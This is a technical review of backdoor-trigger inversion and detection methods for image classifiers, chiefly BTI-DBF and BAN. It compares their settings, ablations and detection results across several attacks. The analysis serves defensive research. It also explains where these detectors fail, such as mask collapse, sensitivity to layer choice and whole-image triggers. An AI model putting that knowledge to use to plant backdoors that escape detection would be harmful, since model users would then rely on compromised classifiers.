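Even without looping over classes, BTI-DBF takes longer with larger images and more clean data. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 77 seconds for BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and 5,793 seconds on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. BAN, which also doesn't loop over classes, took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,133 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

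### Settings and released code

The generator is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to extract its content and then expands it back to full size, with direct connections that carry over fine detail. In the main experiments, the defender has 5% of the clean training images, and both steps use a step size of 0.01. The table compares the other published settings with the commands in Xu and colleagues' released code.

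| Setting | Paper | Released commands |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of the mask | 0 | Not specified |
| Iterations for the mask | 20 | 20 |
| Iterations for the generator | 30 | 30 |
| Image-change limit τ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rounds of inversion and repair | 5 | 5 |
| Unlearning iterations per round | 20 | 30 |
| Generator pretraining | Not described | Separate script, listed first |

The inversion settings agree wherever both sources give them. The commands also include the true target class, although the method is supposed to discover it. This is probably because the file name of each backdoored model that the project supplies includes the target class.

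The word "iteration" is ambiguous. If it meant a single update, 20 updates in the toy model would raise m₁ only to about 0.24, whereas reaching 1 takes nearly 90. With the horse feature's weight still below 0.5, Step 2 would reward changes to that feature.

An iteration more likely means a full pass over the clean images. The paper notes that its pseudocode omits splitting the data into batches. Barišić's 2024 University of Zagreb master's thesis, *Detekcija i otklanjanje napada na duboke neuronske mreže*, which reimplements BTI-DBF, also uses full passes, 20 for the mask and 30 for the generator. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images in batches of 128 make 20 batches, so the mask gets 400 updates and the generator gets 600.

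The most important step missing from the paper is pretraining the generator. An untrained U-Net returns an image that looks nothing like its input, so the change would far exceed τ and the early updates would only reduce it. Pretraining presumably teaches the generator to copy images first. Barišić pretrained the generators on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, more than the 30 passes used for the inversion itself. Timings that omit pretraining understate the time needed by a defender who has no pretrained generator.

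It is hard to tell how visible a change τ allows, because the paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values or say whether the norm is averaged over the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the norm is an ordinary L2 norm, a 2-by-2 color patch that changes each of its 12 values by 0.5 has a norm of 1.73, almost six times the limit. Under those assumptions, the generator could not reproduce a typical BadNets patch at full strength and would have to find a fainter pattern with a similar effect on the features.

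### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Xu and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and identified the target class most reliably between 0.2 and 0.3. Results could worsen on either side of that range. The researchers advise defenders to choose τ according to their needs and their knowledge of likely attacks. Defenders who don't know the trigger would find this difficult, and the experiments could find a good range only because the researchers already knew the correct target class.

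The amount of clean data seems less critical. When Xu and colleagues varied it from 1% to 9% of the training set, more data gave better results, but the method still worked well at 1%. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 images, or about 50 per class. The same percentage leaves far fewer images per class when there are many classes, and even 5% of their 100-class ImageNet subset is only about 25 per class.

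The choice of layer had a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues applied the mask to the output of four different convolutional layers of ResNet-18 and recorded the target identification rate:

| Layer | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (last) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 15 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 16% | 44% |
| 13 | 100% | 90% | 62% | 8% | 78% |
| 11 | 94% | 100% | 20% | 32% | 26% |

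Any of these layers works for the two attacks with a fixed pattern, but only the last layer is reliable for the other three. On IAD, the results at layers 13 and 15 are close to the 10% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network needing more layers to memorize complicated triggers, and recommend the last convolutional layer as the default. The results support that choice for ResNet-18, but also show that a mask can fail badly if the backdoor is not yet separate from the benign features at the chosen layer.

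### What the method assumes

BTI-DBF's central assumption is that the backdoor works through features the model doesn't need for clean images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly relies on latent separation, meaning that clean and triggered images differ clearly in feature space. If a feature is essential for recognizing horses and also carries the trigger, the mask will mark it as benign, and step 2 will avoid the change needed to recover the trigger.

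In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues argue that weights between 0 and 1 make this assumption milder, because a soft mask can treat a feature as partly benign and partly backdoor, whereas ABS assigns each neuron to one or the other. They also say that the soft mask captures interactions between neurons. The argument about partial weights is sound within the limits of the 2m − 1 rule. The claim about interactions is harder to accept, because the mask has a single weight for each feature and uses it for every image, so it cannot describe a backdoor that consists of an unusual combination of ordinary features. Xu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of their own mask in BAN, writing that a fixed mask does not always match the benign and backdoor features.

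Two reviewers questioned whether benign and backdoor features separate. One argued that they would not in a compact model, or when the trigger covers the whole image, as a faint chessboard pattern does. Xu and colleagues replied that the separation concerns features rather than pixels, and tested a chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10. Unlearning reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 0%. That is a good answer about whole-image triggers, but the test used ResNet-18, so the question about compact models remains open.

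The other reviewer pointed out that a class such as horse may have many different clusters of benign features, which could make the direction of the search fairly random. Xu and colleagues responded by repeating their repairs with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute changes, and the attack success rate again fell below 6% for all six attacks. This shows that the choice of distance matters little. The results with 1% of the data are better evidence on whether a few clean images cover the variety within a class, which the L1 experiment doesn't directly test.

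BTI-DBF also assumes that the trigger makes only a small change to the image. Xu and colleagues consider this realistic even for visible triggers, since a BadNets patch alters few pixels. They also tested a 15 by 15 pixel patch, which covers 22% of a CIFAR-10 image, and unlearning still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.86%. Neural Cleanse had trouble with patches of about this size. The successful repair is only indirect evidence that the generator found the patch, but it suggests that the limit on image change is less restrictive than it looks.

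The remaining requirements are full access to the model and clean images with correct labels. The labels matter because the mask objective compares every prediction with the true class. A mislabeled image would push the mask toward features that support the wrong class.

A defender who receives a suspicious dataset instead of a trained model must first train a model on it, which adds considerable time and computation. In the main experiments, the clean images come from the model's own training set, so they match what the model learned as closely as possible. A defender who collects images elsewhere may be less accurate in identifying which features the model needs.

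## How accurate are the triggers BTI-DBF recovers?

Xu and colleagues judge recovered triggers by target identification rate and by feature distance (FD) from the real trigger. In their 2024 experiments, BTI-DBF does very well on target identification. FD is harder to interpret, and the two measures sometimes give conflicting results.

### Naming the target class

Xu and colleagues compared BTI-DBF with five older methods on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the five look for a pattern in the pixels: Neural Cleanse, the improved optimizer of Tao, Shen and colleagues (called Pixel in the comparison) and THTP, which searches for a varied set of candidate triggers. The other two, FeatureRE and UNICORN, also use the model's features. These are the target identification rates on CIFAR-10:

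| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Pixel | THTP | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| LC | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 16% | 28% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| IAD | 18% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

The older methods already handle the three attacks that use a fixed pattern, so BTI-DBF has little room to improve there. Its advantage comes from the other three attacks, which change the pixels differently in each image. No older method exceeds 34% on any of these, apart from UNICORN's 86% on WaNet.

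The results on GTSRB and ImageNet are similar. BTI-DBF identified the target in 94% to 100% of trials for every attack, while the older methods never exceeded 42% on WaNet, IAD or BppAttack. But on the GTSRB models with BadNets, all five older methods scored 100% and BTI-DBF scored 94%.

Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from 50 trials, five on each of ten models, so 98% means one failure. Five runs on each of ten models are weaker evidence than one run on each of 50 models. For example, a method that works on only 74% of models has about a 5% chance of working on all ten. But BTI-DBF scored at least 94% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, so luck is unlikely to explain its results.

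Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 16% or 18% suggests that a method learned almost nothing about the target. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, guessing would score 1%, but the older methods scored between 14% and 34% on WaNet. They apparently picked up some trace of the backdoor there, though far too little for a defender to rely on.

### Did the older methods get a fair test?

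One reviewer noted that UNICORN's scores were much lower than in its original paper. Xu and colleagues replied that the UNICORN paper doesn't measure target identification. This matters because a method that tries every class in turn produces a trigger for each one. If the search is strong enough to push images into any class, every trigger will have a high success rate and the true target won't stand out.

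Xu, Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested UNICORN for their BAN paper. With the default settings, its triggers could mislead any model, so it flagged every model as backdoored, even clean ones. FeatureRE had the opposite problem and failed even on BadNets with its default settings. They suspect the limits on the trigger were too tight.

They adjusted FeatureRE and UNICORN and tested them on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. FeatureRE then flagged 15 of 20 models backdoored with WaNet and 15 of 20 backdoored with IAD. UNICORN flagged all 20 WaNet models and 11 of 20 IAD models, but also 6 of 20 clean models. Xu and colleagues used the default settings for both methods, which may explain part of BTI-DBF's lead.

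FeatureRE did better still in the paper that introduced it, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). Using only 10 clean images per class, it flagged 18 of 20 WaNet models and 19 of 20 IAD models, with one false alarm among 20 clean models. In the BTI-DBF experiments, it had about 250 images per class but identified the target in 18% and 22% of trials.

These figures measure different things, since a scanner can flag a backdoored model but name the wrong class. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. FeatureRE flags a class only if the recovered trigger works on more than 80% of images, and the single false alarm suggests that classes without a backdoor rarely exceed that threshold.

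BTI-DBF's advantage over Neural Cleanse is better established than its advantage over FeatureRE and UNICORN. In the BAN experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 ResNet-18 models backdoored with IAD and none of the 20 backdoored with BppAttack.

### What the mask contributes

The most direct test of the separation step is to leave it out. Xu and colleagues did this by setting every weight in the feature mask to 0, which marks all features as suspect. The generator's objective then becomes

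‖(z − z′) · 0‖ − ‖(z − z′) · 1‖ = −‖z − z′‖

where z holds the features of the clean image and z′ those of the generated one. The generator now tries only to change the features as much as it can within the limit τ. This amounts to an adversarial search with no target class and no protection for benign features.

| Attack | Target identified, no mask | Target identified, with mask | FD, no mask | FD, with mask |
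|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 68% | 100% | 8.33 | 7.81 |
| Blended | 42% | 100% | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| LC | 58% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| WaNet | 24% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| IAD | 22% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| BppAttack | 44% | 98% | 10.34 | 6.38 |

BTI-DBF's accuracy depends on its mask. Without it, BTI-DBF does about as well as the pixel-based methods on WaNet and IAD, so its generator's ability to produce a different change for every image doesn't fully explain the method's success. On BadNets, BTI-DBF without the mask does worse than Neural Cleanse.

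All six scores without the mask are still above the 10% expected from guessing. A backdoor lets a small change to the image change the features a lot, so a search for the largest feature change will sometimes find it. This agrees with the argument in Universal Soldier that universal adversarial perturbations tend to exploit a backdoor. The results for WaNet and IAD show that such a search often finds something other than the backdoor.

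The ablation doesn't show that the mask has isolated the backdoor. Protecting benign features rules out many false solutions, which could improve the results even if many of the remaining features are unrelated to the backdoor. A stricter control would shuffle the mask, keeping the same weights but assigning them to random features. If a shuffled mask worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from restricting the search, regardless of which features the mask protected. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

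### When feature distance and target identification disagree

On Blended, the mask raises the target identification rate from 42% to 100%, but the feature distance worsens slightly, from 1.53 to 1.79. On LC, identification improves from 58% to 100% while the distance stays at 0.09. A reader who looked only at the distance would conclude that the mask doesn't help on either attack.

Comparisons between methods show the same conflict. Neural Cleanse usually names the wrong class on IAD despite its distance of 0.09. On ImageNet, BTI-DBF doesn't have the lowest distance on three of the five attacks:

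| Attack on ImageNet | Method with lowest FD | Its FD | Its target identification | BTI-DBF's FD | BTI-DBF's target identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pixel | 0.07 | 92% | 0.24 | 98% |
| Blended | Pixel | 0.15 | 96% | 0.33 | 100% |
| IAD | UNICORN | 0.27 | 32% | 0.29 | 100% |

A method with a large distance can also identify the target perfectly. On the GTSRB models with BadNets, FeatureRE's distance was 304.06 and BTI-DBF's was 8.03, yet FeatureRE identified the target in every trial and BTI-DBF did so in 94% of trials.

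Xu and colleagues note that some methods get a small distance but the wrong target, and leave the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that the distance counts every difference between two sets of features equally, while a prediction depends on which side of a decision boundary the features fall on. In the toy model of horses and airplanes, a clean horse image has a horse score of 2 and an airplane score of 0. The real trigger raises the airplane score to 3, so the model predicts "airplane".

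Suppose one recovered trigger raises the airplane score to 1.9 and another raises it to 8. The first trigger's result is only 1.1 away from the real trigger's, so it scores better on feature distance, even though the model still predicts "horse". The second trigger's result is 5 away, but it produces the attacker's label.

The distances are also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't report how far clean images are from their triggered versions to begin with. Neural Cleanse's distance of 0.09 on IAD would be an excellent result if that starting distance were 5, but would mean it had recovered almost nothing if the starting distance were 0.10. Other researchers could measure the starting distance, since Xu and colleagues have released backdoored models with the information needed to recreate the triggers.

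### What both metrics miss

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* offers a useful way to describe what inversion should find. It defines a backdoor region R_t, the part of feature space into which the attacker's trigger moves images. This region lies within the larger set of features that the model assigns to the target class y_t:

R_t ⊆ {z : the head predicts y_t}

Target identification checks only whether a recovered trigger belongs to the larger set, which includes ordinary class features. For example, adding wings to a horse image also produces the prediction "airplane", so wings would pass the test if the target class were airplane. Feature distance is too narrow because it measures how close the recovered trigger comes to the exact features the attacker's trigger produces. An alternative trigger that looks different and reaches another part of the same region would activate the backdoor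 but have a worse distance.

Target identification also does not measure how well the recovered trigger works. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, and the model assigns 280 to the target class and 80 to each of the other nine. The trial counts as a success because the target is the most frequent prediction, just as it would if the model had assigned all 1,000 images to the target. The share of generated images classified as the target would distinguish these cases, but Xu and colleagues report only the identification rate.

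Every model in this test has a backdoor, which is a more serious gap for a defender. A clean model would also predict some class most often for the generator's images, so the identification rate doesn't show whether a defender could tell a clean model from a backdoored one. The reviewer who questioned UNICORN's scores also objected that the paper doesn't demonstrate backdoor detection. Xu, Liu and colleagues included clean models and report much lower detection rates for BTI-DBF on three of the attacks.

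*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, also compares how well methods separate clean from backdoored models. On CIFAR-10 models from BackdoorBench, a standard backdoor benchmark, BTI-DBF's accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across the six attacks that Xu and colleagues also used. It beat Neural Cleanse, Pixel, THTP and UNICORN on all six, which supports the original ranking, but its accuracy was well below what a 98% or 100% identification rate might suggest.

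BTI-DBF did much worse on the models from the TrojAI competition. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% in the earliest round tested to 54.3% in round 11, which is barely better than guessing if half the models are clean. Mirzaei and colleagues report that in these rounds, the triggers recovered by earlier methods, including BTI-DBF, often looked like adversarial noise. They gave the methods 1% of the clean data, whereas BTI-DBF normally uses 5%. Having less data may have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF still worked well with 1% on CIFAR-10.

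The type of trigger may also matter. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents an attack that spreads a dense pattern over the whole image. Against this attack, BTI-DBF generated images that the model assigned about evenly to the classes, so no target class stood out.

### Does the recovered trigger look like the real one?

Xu and colleagues also show examples of recovered triggers for BadNets, WaNet and IAD on CIFAR-10. Only BTI-DBF reproduces the shape of all three. The colors sometimes differ from the originals. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network responding to a broader range of colors than the attacker used.

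The examples in the BTI-DBF paper do not include Blended. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and found that it recovered the BadNets trigger well, but that its Blended trigger differed significantly from the real one. Three people worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor result. However, *REFINE* uses this result to argue for its own defense, which avoids inversion, and the evidence is a few example images.

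BTI-DBF also looks excellent against Blended on both numerical measures. On CIFAR-10, it identified the target every time and had the lowest feature distance of the six methods. The trigger was random noise mixed faintly into the image. A different noise pattern could plausibly affect the features in a similar way without resembling the original, which would make all these results compatible.

Chen, Shao and colleagues suggest a less favorable explanation, warning that inversion methods often find "pseudo-triggers", patterns that exploit the model's general weakness to adversarial perturbations. We cannot tell which explanation is right by looking at the recovered trigger, because it would look wrong in either case.

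According to Sun and colleagues, researchers long prioritized finding the target class over recovering the trigger accurately, partly because even correct detections often produced triggers that looked little like the original. They argue that accuracy now matters more because newer attacks hide their triggers among the image's own features, and an imprecise search may return those features instead of the trigger.

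### Other architectures, settings and running time

BTI-DBF also identifies targets accurately on other networks. Xu and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, two other convolutional networks, and with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Target identification rates ranged from 88% to 100%. The lowest were 88% for WaNet on the ViT and 90% for BadNets on DenseNet-121. Xu and colleagues don't say where they applied the mask in the ViT, which lacks the kind of final convolutional layer the method normally uses.

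The choice of layer is a much greater risk, since BTI-DBF is reliable on IAD only at the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE seems less sensitive to this choice. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, its detection accuracy on IAD was 85% at the earliest layer tested and 95% at the last. Guessing would give 50%, since half of those models were clean.

A probable reason is that FeatureRE optimizes its trigger toward a candidate class, so the model's predictions still guide the search when the features are poorly separated. BTI-DBF's generator relies entirely on the mask. BTI-DBF's results don't improve steadily at later layers, although the FeatureRE paper argues that once benign and backdoor features separate at one layer, they stay separate in all later ones. On BppAttack, BTI-DBF did worse at layer 15 than at layer 13.

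The amount of clean data may matter more than the tests of BTI-DBF suggest. FeatureRE's accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 10 images per class, but Xu and colleagues never tested BTI-DBF with fewer than about 50 per class on CIFAR-10.

BTI-DBF has a clearer advantage in speed, especially with many classes. On CIFAR-10, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 298 seconds for FeatureRE, almost four times as long as BTI-DBF. On their 200-class ImageNet subset, FeatureRE took more than two hours for a single class, or over 400 hours for a full scan, while BTI-DBF scanned the whole model in under two hours.

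## Does the mask really separate backdoor features?

BTI-DBF works much better with its mask than without it, but that improvement doesn't show which features the mask has marked. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that the mask can mark almost every feature as benign, leaving few features to search for a backdoor. They add a term to correct this and propose their own detector, BAN, which looks for backdoors by adding noise to the model's weights. In their tests, the original BTI-DBF does far worse than its developers reported.

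### Why the mask can fill with ones

BTI-DBF chooses its mask m by minimizing the loss on the features it keeps, z · m, minus the loss on the leftover features, z · (1 − m). In ResNet-18 the head is a single linear layer, so we can work out how the objective responds to one mask weight. As mᵢ rises, the objective changes at the rate

−zᵢ · aᵢ − zᵢ · bᵢ

aᵢ measures how much feature i favors the correct class over the average class. The average gives more weight to classes to which the head assigns high probability based on the kept features. bᵢ is the same quantity for the leftover features. The features zᵢ are never negative in this network.

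If a feature favors the correct class, aᵢ and bᵢ are both positive, and both terms push its weight up, because keeping the feature lowers the loss on the kept features and removing it from the leftover features raises the loss there. Since training has made most features useful for the correct class, most weights move toward 1.

A mask of all ones scores very well. It makes the leftover features all zero, and with ten classes their loss is about ln 10, or 2.30. If the model's normal loss is 0.05, the objective is 0.05 − 2.30 = −2.25. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe the leftover term as ignored at this point, but it accounts for nearly the whole score.

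The objective lowers a feature's weight only if the feature is active on clean images and favors wrong classes. A backdoor feature meets both conditions if clean images activate it slightly, as in the two-channel example. If clean images don't activate a feature at all, its weight stays at its initial value.

An all-ones mask also disables the generator. Its objective becomes

‖(z − z′) · 1‖ − ‖(z − z′) · 0‖ = ‖z − z′‖

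which is smallest when the generator returns the original image. The model then classifies the generated images correctly, no target class stands out, and a backdoored model looks clean.

### A penalty on the size of the mask

The remedy is to add the sum of the mask's weights, known as its L1 norm, to the objective:

L(head(z · m), y) − L(head(z · (1 − m)), y) + λ · |m|

The penalty pushes every weight down equally hard. If a feature is inactive on clean images, nothing counteracts the penalty, so its weight falls to 0 even if it started at 1. This removes the dependence on the starting value and marks inactive backdoor features as suspect.

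The mask also marks features that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Its values for silent features in a clean network fall to 0 in the same way. So do its values for redundant benign features, because once the kept features classify an image confidently, one more useful feature barely lowers the loss, possibly by less than the penalty for keeping it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tried different values of λ on a CIFAR-10 model whose mask has 8,192 weights:

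| λ | Loss on leftover features | Loss on kept features | Sum of mask weights (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 8,189 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 0.27 | 8,131 |
| 0.7 | 2.24 | 0.26 | 7,898 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 597 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 22 |

Without the penalty, the mask is almost entirely ones, as the paper predicts. When the penalty rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the share of the total weight that the mask keeps drops abruptly from 96% to 7%, and the features it leaves out then classify clean images better than the ones it keeps. The chosen value, 0.75, is within this range, so small differences between models could decide which kind of mask a defender gets.

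### Testing BTI-DBF again

Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of five attacks, plus 20 clean models, and counted how many each method flagged as backdoored. They call the penalized version BTI-DBF*.

| Models | Original BTI-DBF | Penalized BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BadNets | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
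| Blended | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| WaNet | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| IAD | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| BppAttack | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Across all 120 models, clean and backdoored, the original version is correct 59% of the time. Neural Cleanse has the same accuracy but nearly the opposite pattern of detections. It catches every BadNets and Blended model and misses IAD and BppAttack.

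The gains from the penalty are strong evidence that the mask caused most of the misses in this experiment. If the trigger had been too large for the generator's limit on image changes, for example, a different mask would not have raised the Blended result from 0 to 20.

The penalized version is less reliable on other networks. It wrongly flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models and 3 of 20 clean DenseNet121 models. It also missed 6 of 20 BppAttack models on VGG16, and 6 of 20 each for WaNet and IAD on DenseNet121.

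The penalty may contribute to these false alarms by marking silent or redundant features in clean networks as suspect. But there are no matching results for the original version on VGG16 or DenseNet121, so we can't tell how many it would have given. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the penalty reduced false alarms from 3 of 10 clean models to none.

The penalty helped less on Tiny-ImageNet, another 200-class dataset. It raised detection of WaNet from 4 to 6 of 10 models but lowered detection of IAD from 9 to 8, though a difference of one model in ten means little.

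### What the leftover features contain

Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to differences in how prominent backdoor features are. They call a backdoor feature prominent if it differs clearly from benign features and strongly misleads the model. They think WaNet, IAD and BppAttack produce prominent features, while BadNets and Blended produce weaker ones. If so, methods that search for large differences in feature space would miss the simplest attacks. This could explain why FeatureRE, for example, flagged only 14 of 20 BadNets models when Neural Cleanse flagged all 20.

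Their main evidence is the loss on the leftover features, measured with and without the penalty:

| Attack | Mask sum, no penalty | Leftover loss, no penalty | Mask sum, with penalty | Leftover loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8,054 | 2.17 | 2,259 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 8,118 | 2.22 | 2,085 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 | 2.39 | 7,401 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 | 2.25 | 7,899 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 | 2.78 | 7,148 | 2.80 |

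Without the penalty, BadNets has a high leftover loss of 2.17. Xu, Liu and colleagues think this happens because the mask leaves out so little that the head receives mostly zeros, not because of a backdoor signal. With the penalty, the loss drops to 0.26 for BadNets but stays high for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, which they take as a sign that those three attacks have more prominent backdoor features.

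"Separating Benign from Backdoor Features in Trigger Inversion" doesn't compare these losses with ln 10 (about 2.30), the loss from an input that contains no information. The losses for WaNet (2.34) and IAD (2.25) are close to that value, as is the 2.17 that the paper dismisses for BadNets. The penalty also hardly changes the IAD mask, which still keeps 96% of the total weight. A high leftover loss is therefore not enough to show that the mask has found a backdoor.

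The leftover features can be informative even when the loss is near 2.30. Suppose that with all its features, the model scores the correct class 10 points above every other class. The unpenalized BadNets mask leaves out 1.7% of the total weight. If it left out 1.7% of every feature, the lead from the leftover features alone would be 0.17 and the loss would be 2.15. The head would still classify every image correctly, but with very little confidence.

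The same calculation gives 2.22 for Blended, which matches the measured loss. For both attacks, the leftover features could be a faint copy of all the features, with no separation.

For WaNet and IAD, however, leaving out an equal share of every feature would give losses of about 1.78 and 1.98, well below the measured 2.39 and 2.25. The calculated losses depend on the assumed lead of 10 points, but the gap suggests that the mask did pick out features with little useful class information, which could be backdoor features or just unhelpful ones.

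BppAttack provides the clearest evidence of a misleading signal. Its leftover loss of about 2.8 is well above 2.30, so the leftover features must favor wrong classes. This doesn't show that they favor the attacker's target. Researchers who planted the backdoor, unlike a defender, could test that directly by passing triggered images through the model, giving the head only the leftover features, and counting how often it predicts the target class.

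With the penalty, the BadNets mask leaves out 72% of the total weight, but the left-out features classify clean images almost as well as the kept ones, with a loss of 0.26 compared to 0.21. The penalty has split redundant benign features between the two groups. BTI-DBF nevertheless detects most BadNets models with the penalty, perhaps because the generator can now change many more features, including those that carry the trigger.

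A backdoor's prominence also depends on how much data the attacker poisons. When Xu, Liu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training images for BadNets, the leftover loss was 0.35 at 5%, 2.06 at 10%, 2.43 at 20% and 4.27 at 50%. The values at 20% and above exceed ln 10, so BadNets can also produce leftover features that mislead the model. The jump between 5% and 10% is harder to interpret, because the mask could have switched from keeping few features to keeping nearly all of them.

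### How BAN uses noise

Clean images may not activate a backdoor feature, so they provide little evidence about it. BAN is designed to activate such features when the trigger is unknown, by changing the model's weights instead of the image.

It multiplies each neuron's weights by (1 + δ) and its bias by (1 + ξ), with separate values of δ and ξ for each neuron. It then searches for the values that most increase the classification loss on clean images, subject to a limit on their size. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.3 and the search takes 30 steps from a random start.

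For example, suppose a clean image gives a neuron an input of 0.9, and the neuron has a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. The total is −0.1, and the neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so it doesn't activate. Raising the weight by 30% and shrinking the bias by 30% gives 1.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.47, so the same image now activates it.

In a clean model, this kind of noise should spread the errors over many classes. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to raise the loss may be to activate the backdoor, which sends many images to the target class. But noise alone gave inconsistent results from one search to the next, and Xu, Liu and colleagues say in their conference slides that it isn't precise enough for detection.

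BAN therefore adds the penalized mask. It learns the mask from clean images, runs the same images through the noisy model, and gives the head only the leftover features:

head(z_noisy · (1 − m))

If the predictions concentrate on one class, BAN flags the model and identifies that class as the target. For all-to-all attacks, it analyzes the predictions for each true class separately.

Xu, Liu and colleagues give an example with a small network that has no convolutional layers. BAN assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class in a model with a BadNets backdoor, compared with 419 in a clean model. An even spread over ten classes would put 500 in each.

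Across ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, BAN flagged 290 of 300 backdoored models and none of the 60 clean ones. The penalized BTI-DBF flagged 260 of the backdoored models and 9 of the clean ones. BAN's weakest result was on VGG16 models with the Blended attack, where it flagged 17 of 20. It also flagged all 80 backdoored models tested on GTSRB, and 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 models with the label-consistent attack.

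These are the best detection results in the comparison, and BAN needs a set of clean images only 1% the size of the training set. BAN flags a model when a large enough share of its predictions fall in one class, but the paper doesn't give the cutoff. Without it, a defender can't apply the same test, and it is hard to judge how much the lack of false alarms depends on the cutoff chosen. Even with a fixed cutoff, finding no false alarms among 60 clean models is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 5%.

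BAN can succeed without cleanly separating benign and backdoor features. It flagged every BadNets model on ResNet-18, although the penalized mask in the BadNets example left out features that still classified clean images well. That result probably owes much to the noise. BAN can replace BTI-DBF as a detector, but it doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so it can't supply triggered images for unlearning. Instead, it repairs models by fine-tuning them with the noise.

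### Can both sets of results be right?

On the Blended attack, Xu and colleagues report that BTI-DBF identified the target class in every trial, while Xu, Liu and colleagues report that it flagged none of 20 models. Part of the gap could come from the metrics, because the target class counts as identified if it is the most common prediction, whereas a detector may require it to dominate the predictions before flagging a model.

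This can't be the whole explanation if the mask collapsed. With an all-ones mask, the generator would copy its input, and the most common prediction would match the target about 10% of the time. Perfect target identification suggests that the masks in the original experiments did not fill with ones. They must also have moved well away from all zeros, since BTI-DBF identified only 42% of the Blended targets with a mask of zeros.

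The starting value could explain such a difference, because a mask that starts at 0, as in the published algorithm, leaves silent features marked as suspect. Xu, Liu and colleagues say they used the default settings for BTI-DBF, but don't give a starting value for the masks they analyze. In their test of λ, the entries of the unpenalized mask fell short of 1 by a total of only 3.38. If that mask had started at 0, at most three of the 8,192 features could have been silent on clean images. So either silent features are very rare in that model, or the mask didn't start at 0.

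The mask also depends on the size and number of updates. A search that starts at 0 and stops early may raise the mask values of the most useful features above 0.5 and leave the rest below it. The generator could use that mask even if more updates would have filled it with ones.

The published algorithm updates the mask by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. If the loss is averaged over images and the correct class leads by 10 points, the average mask weight would be below 0.01 after 400 updates. A working implementation must therefore take larger steps, perhaps by summing the loss over images or using an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight. BAN uses Adam for its own mask, but the released BTI-DBF commands don't name an optimizer.

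The scale of the penalty in BAN is also unclear. If |m| is a plain sum, the WaNet mask would have a penalty of 0.75 × 7,401, or about 5,551, and a mask of zeros would score far better. Dividing the sum by the number of weights doesn't fit either, because the BadNets mask found without the penalty would then score better on the penalized objective than the mask found with it (−1.29 versus 0.16, where lower is better). Anyone reproducing the fix needs the scale used in the code, and possibly the stopping point.

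The two groups also trained different backdoors:

| Setting on CIFAR-10 | BTI-DBF experiments | BAN experiments |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2 × 2 pixels | 3 × 3 pixels |
| Share of trigger in Blended | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Training length | 300 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the BAN experiments, BadNets and Blended each poisoned 5% of the training images. Xu and colleagues don't state a rate for their CIFAR-10 models. The rate could matter because it strongly affected the leftover loss for BadNets. A larger patch and a stronger Blended trigger also change the image more, which could make them harder for BTI-DBF's generator to reproduce within its limit.

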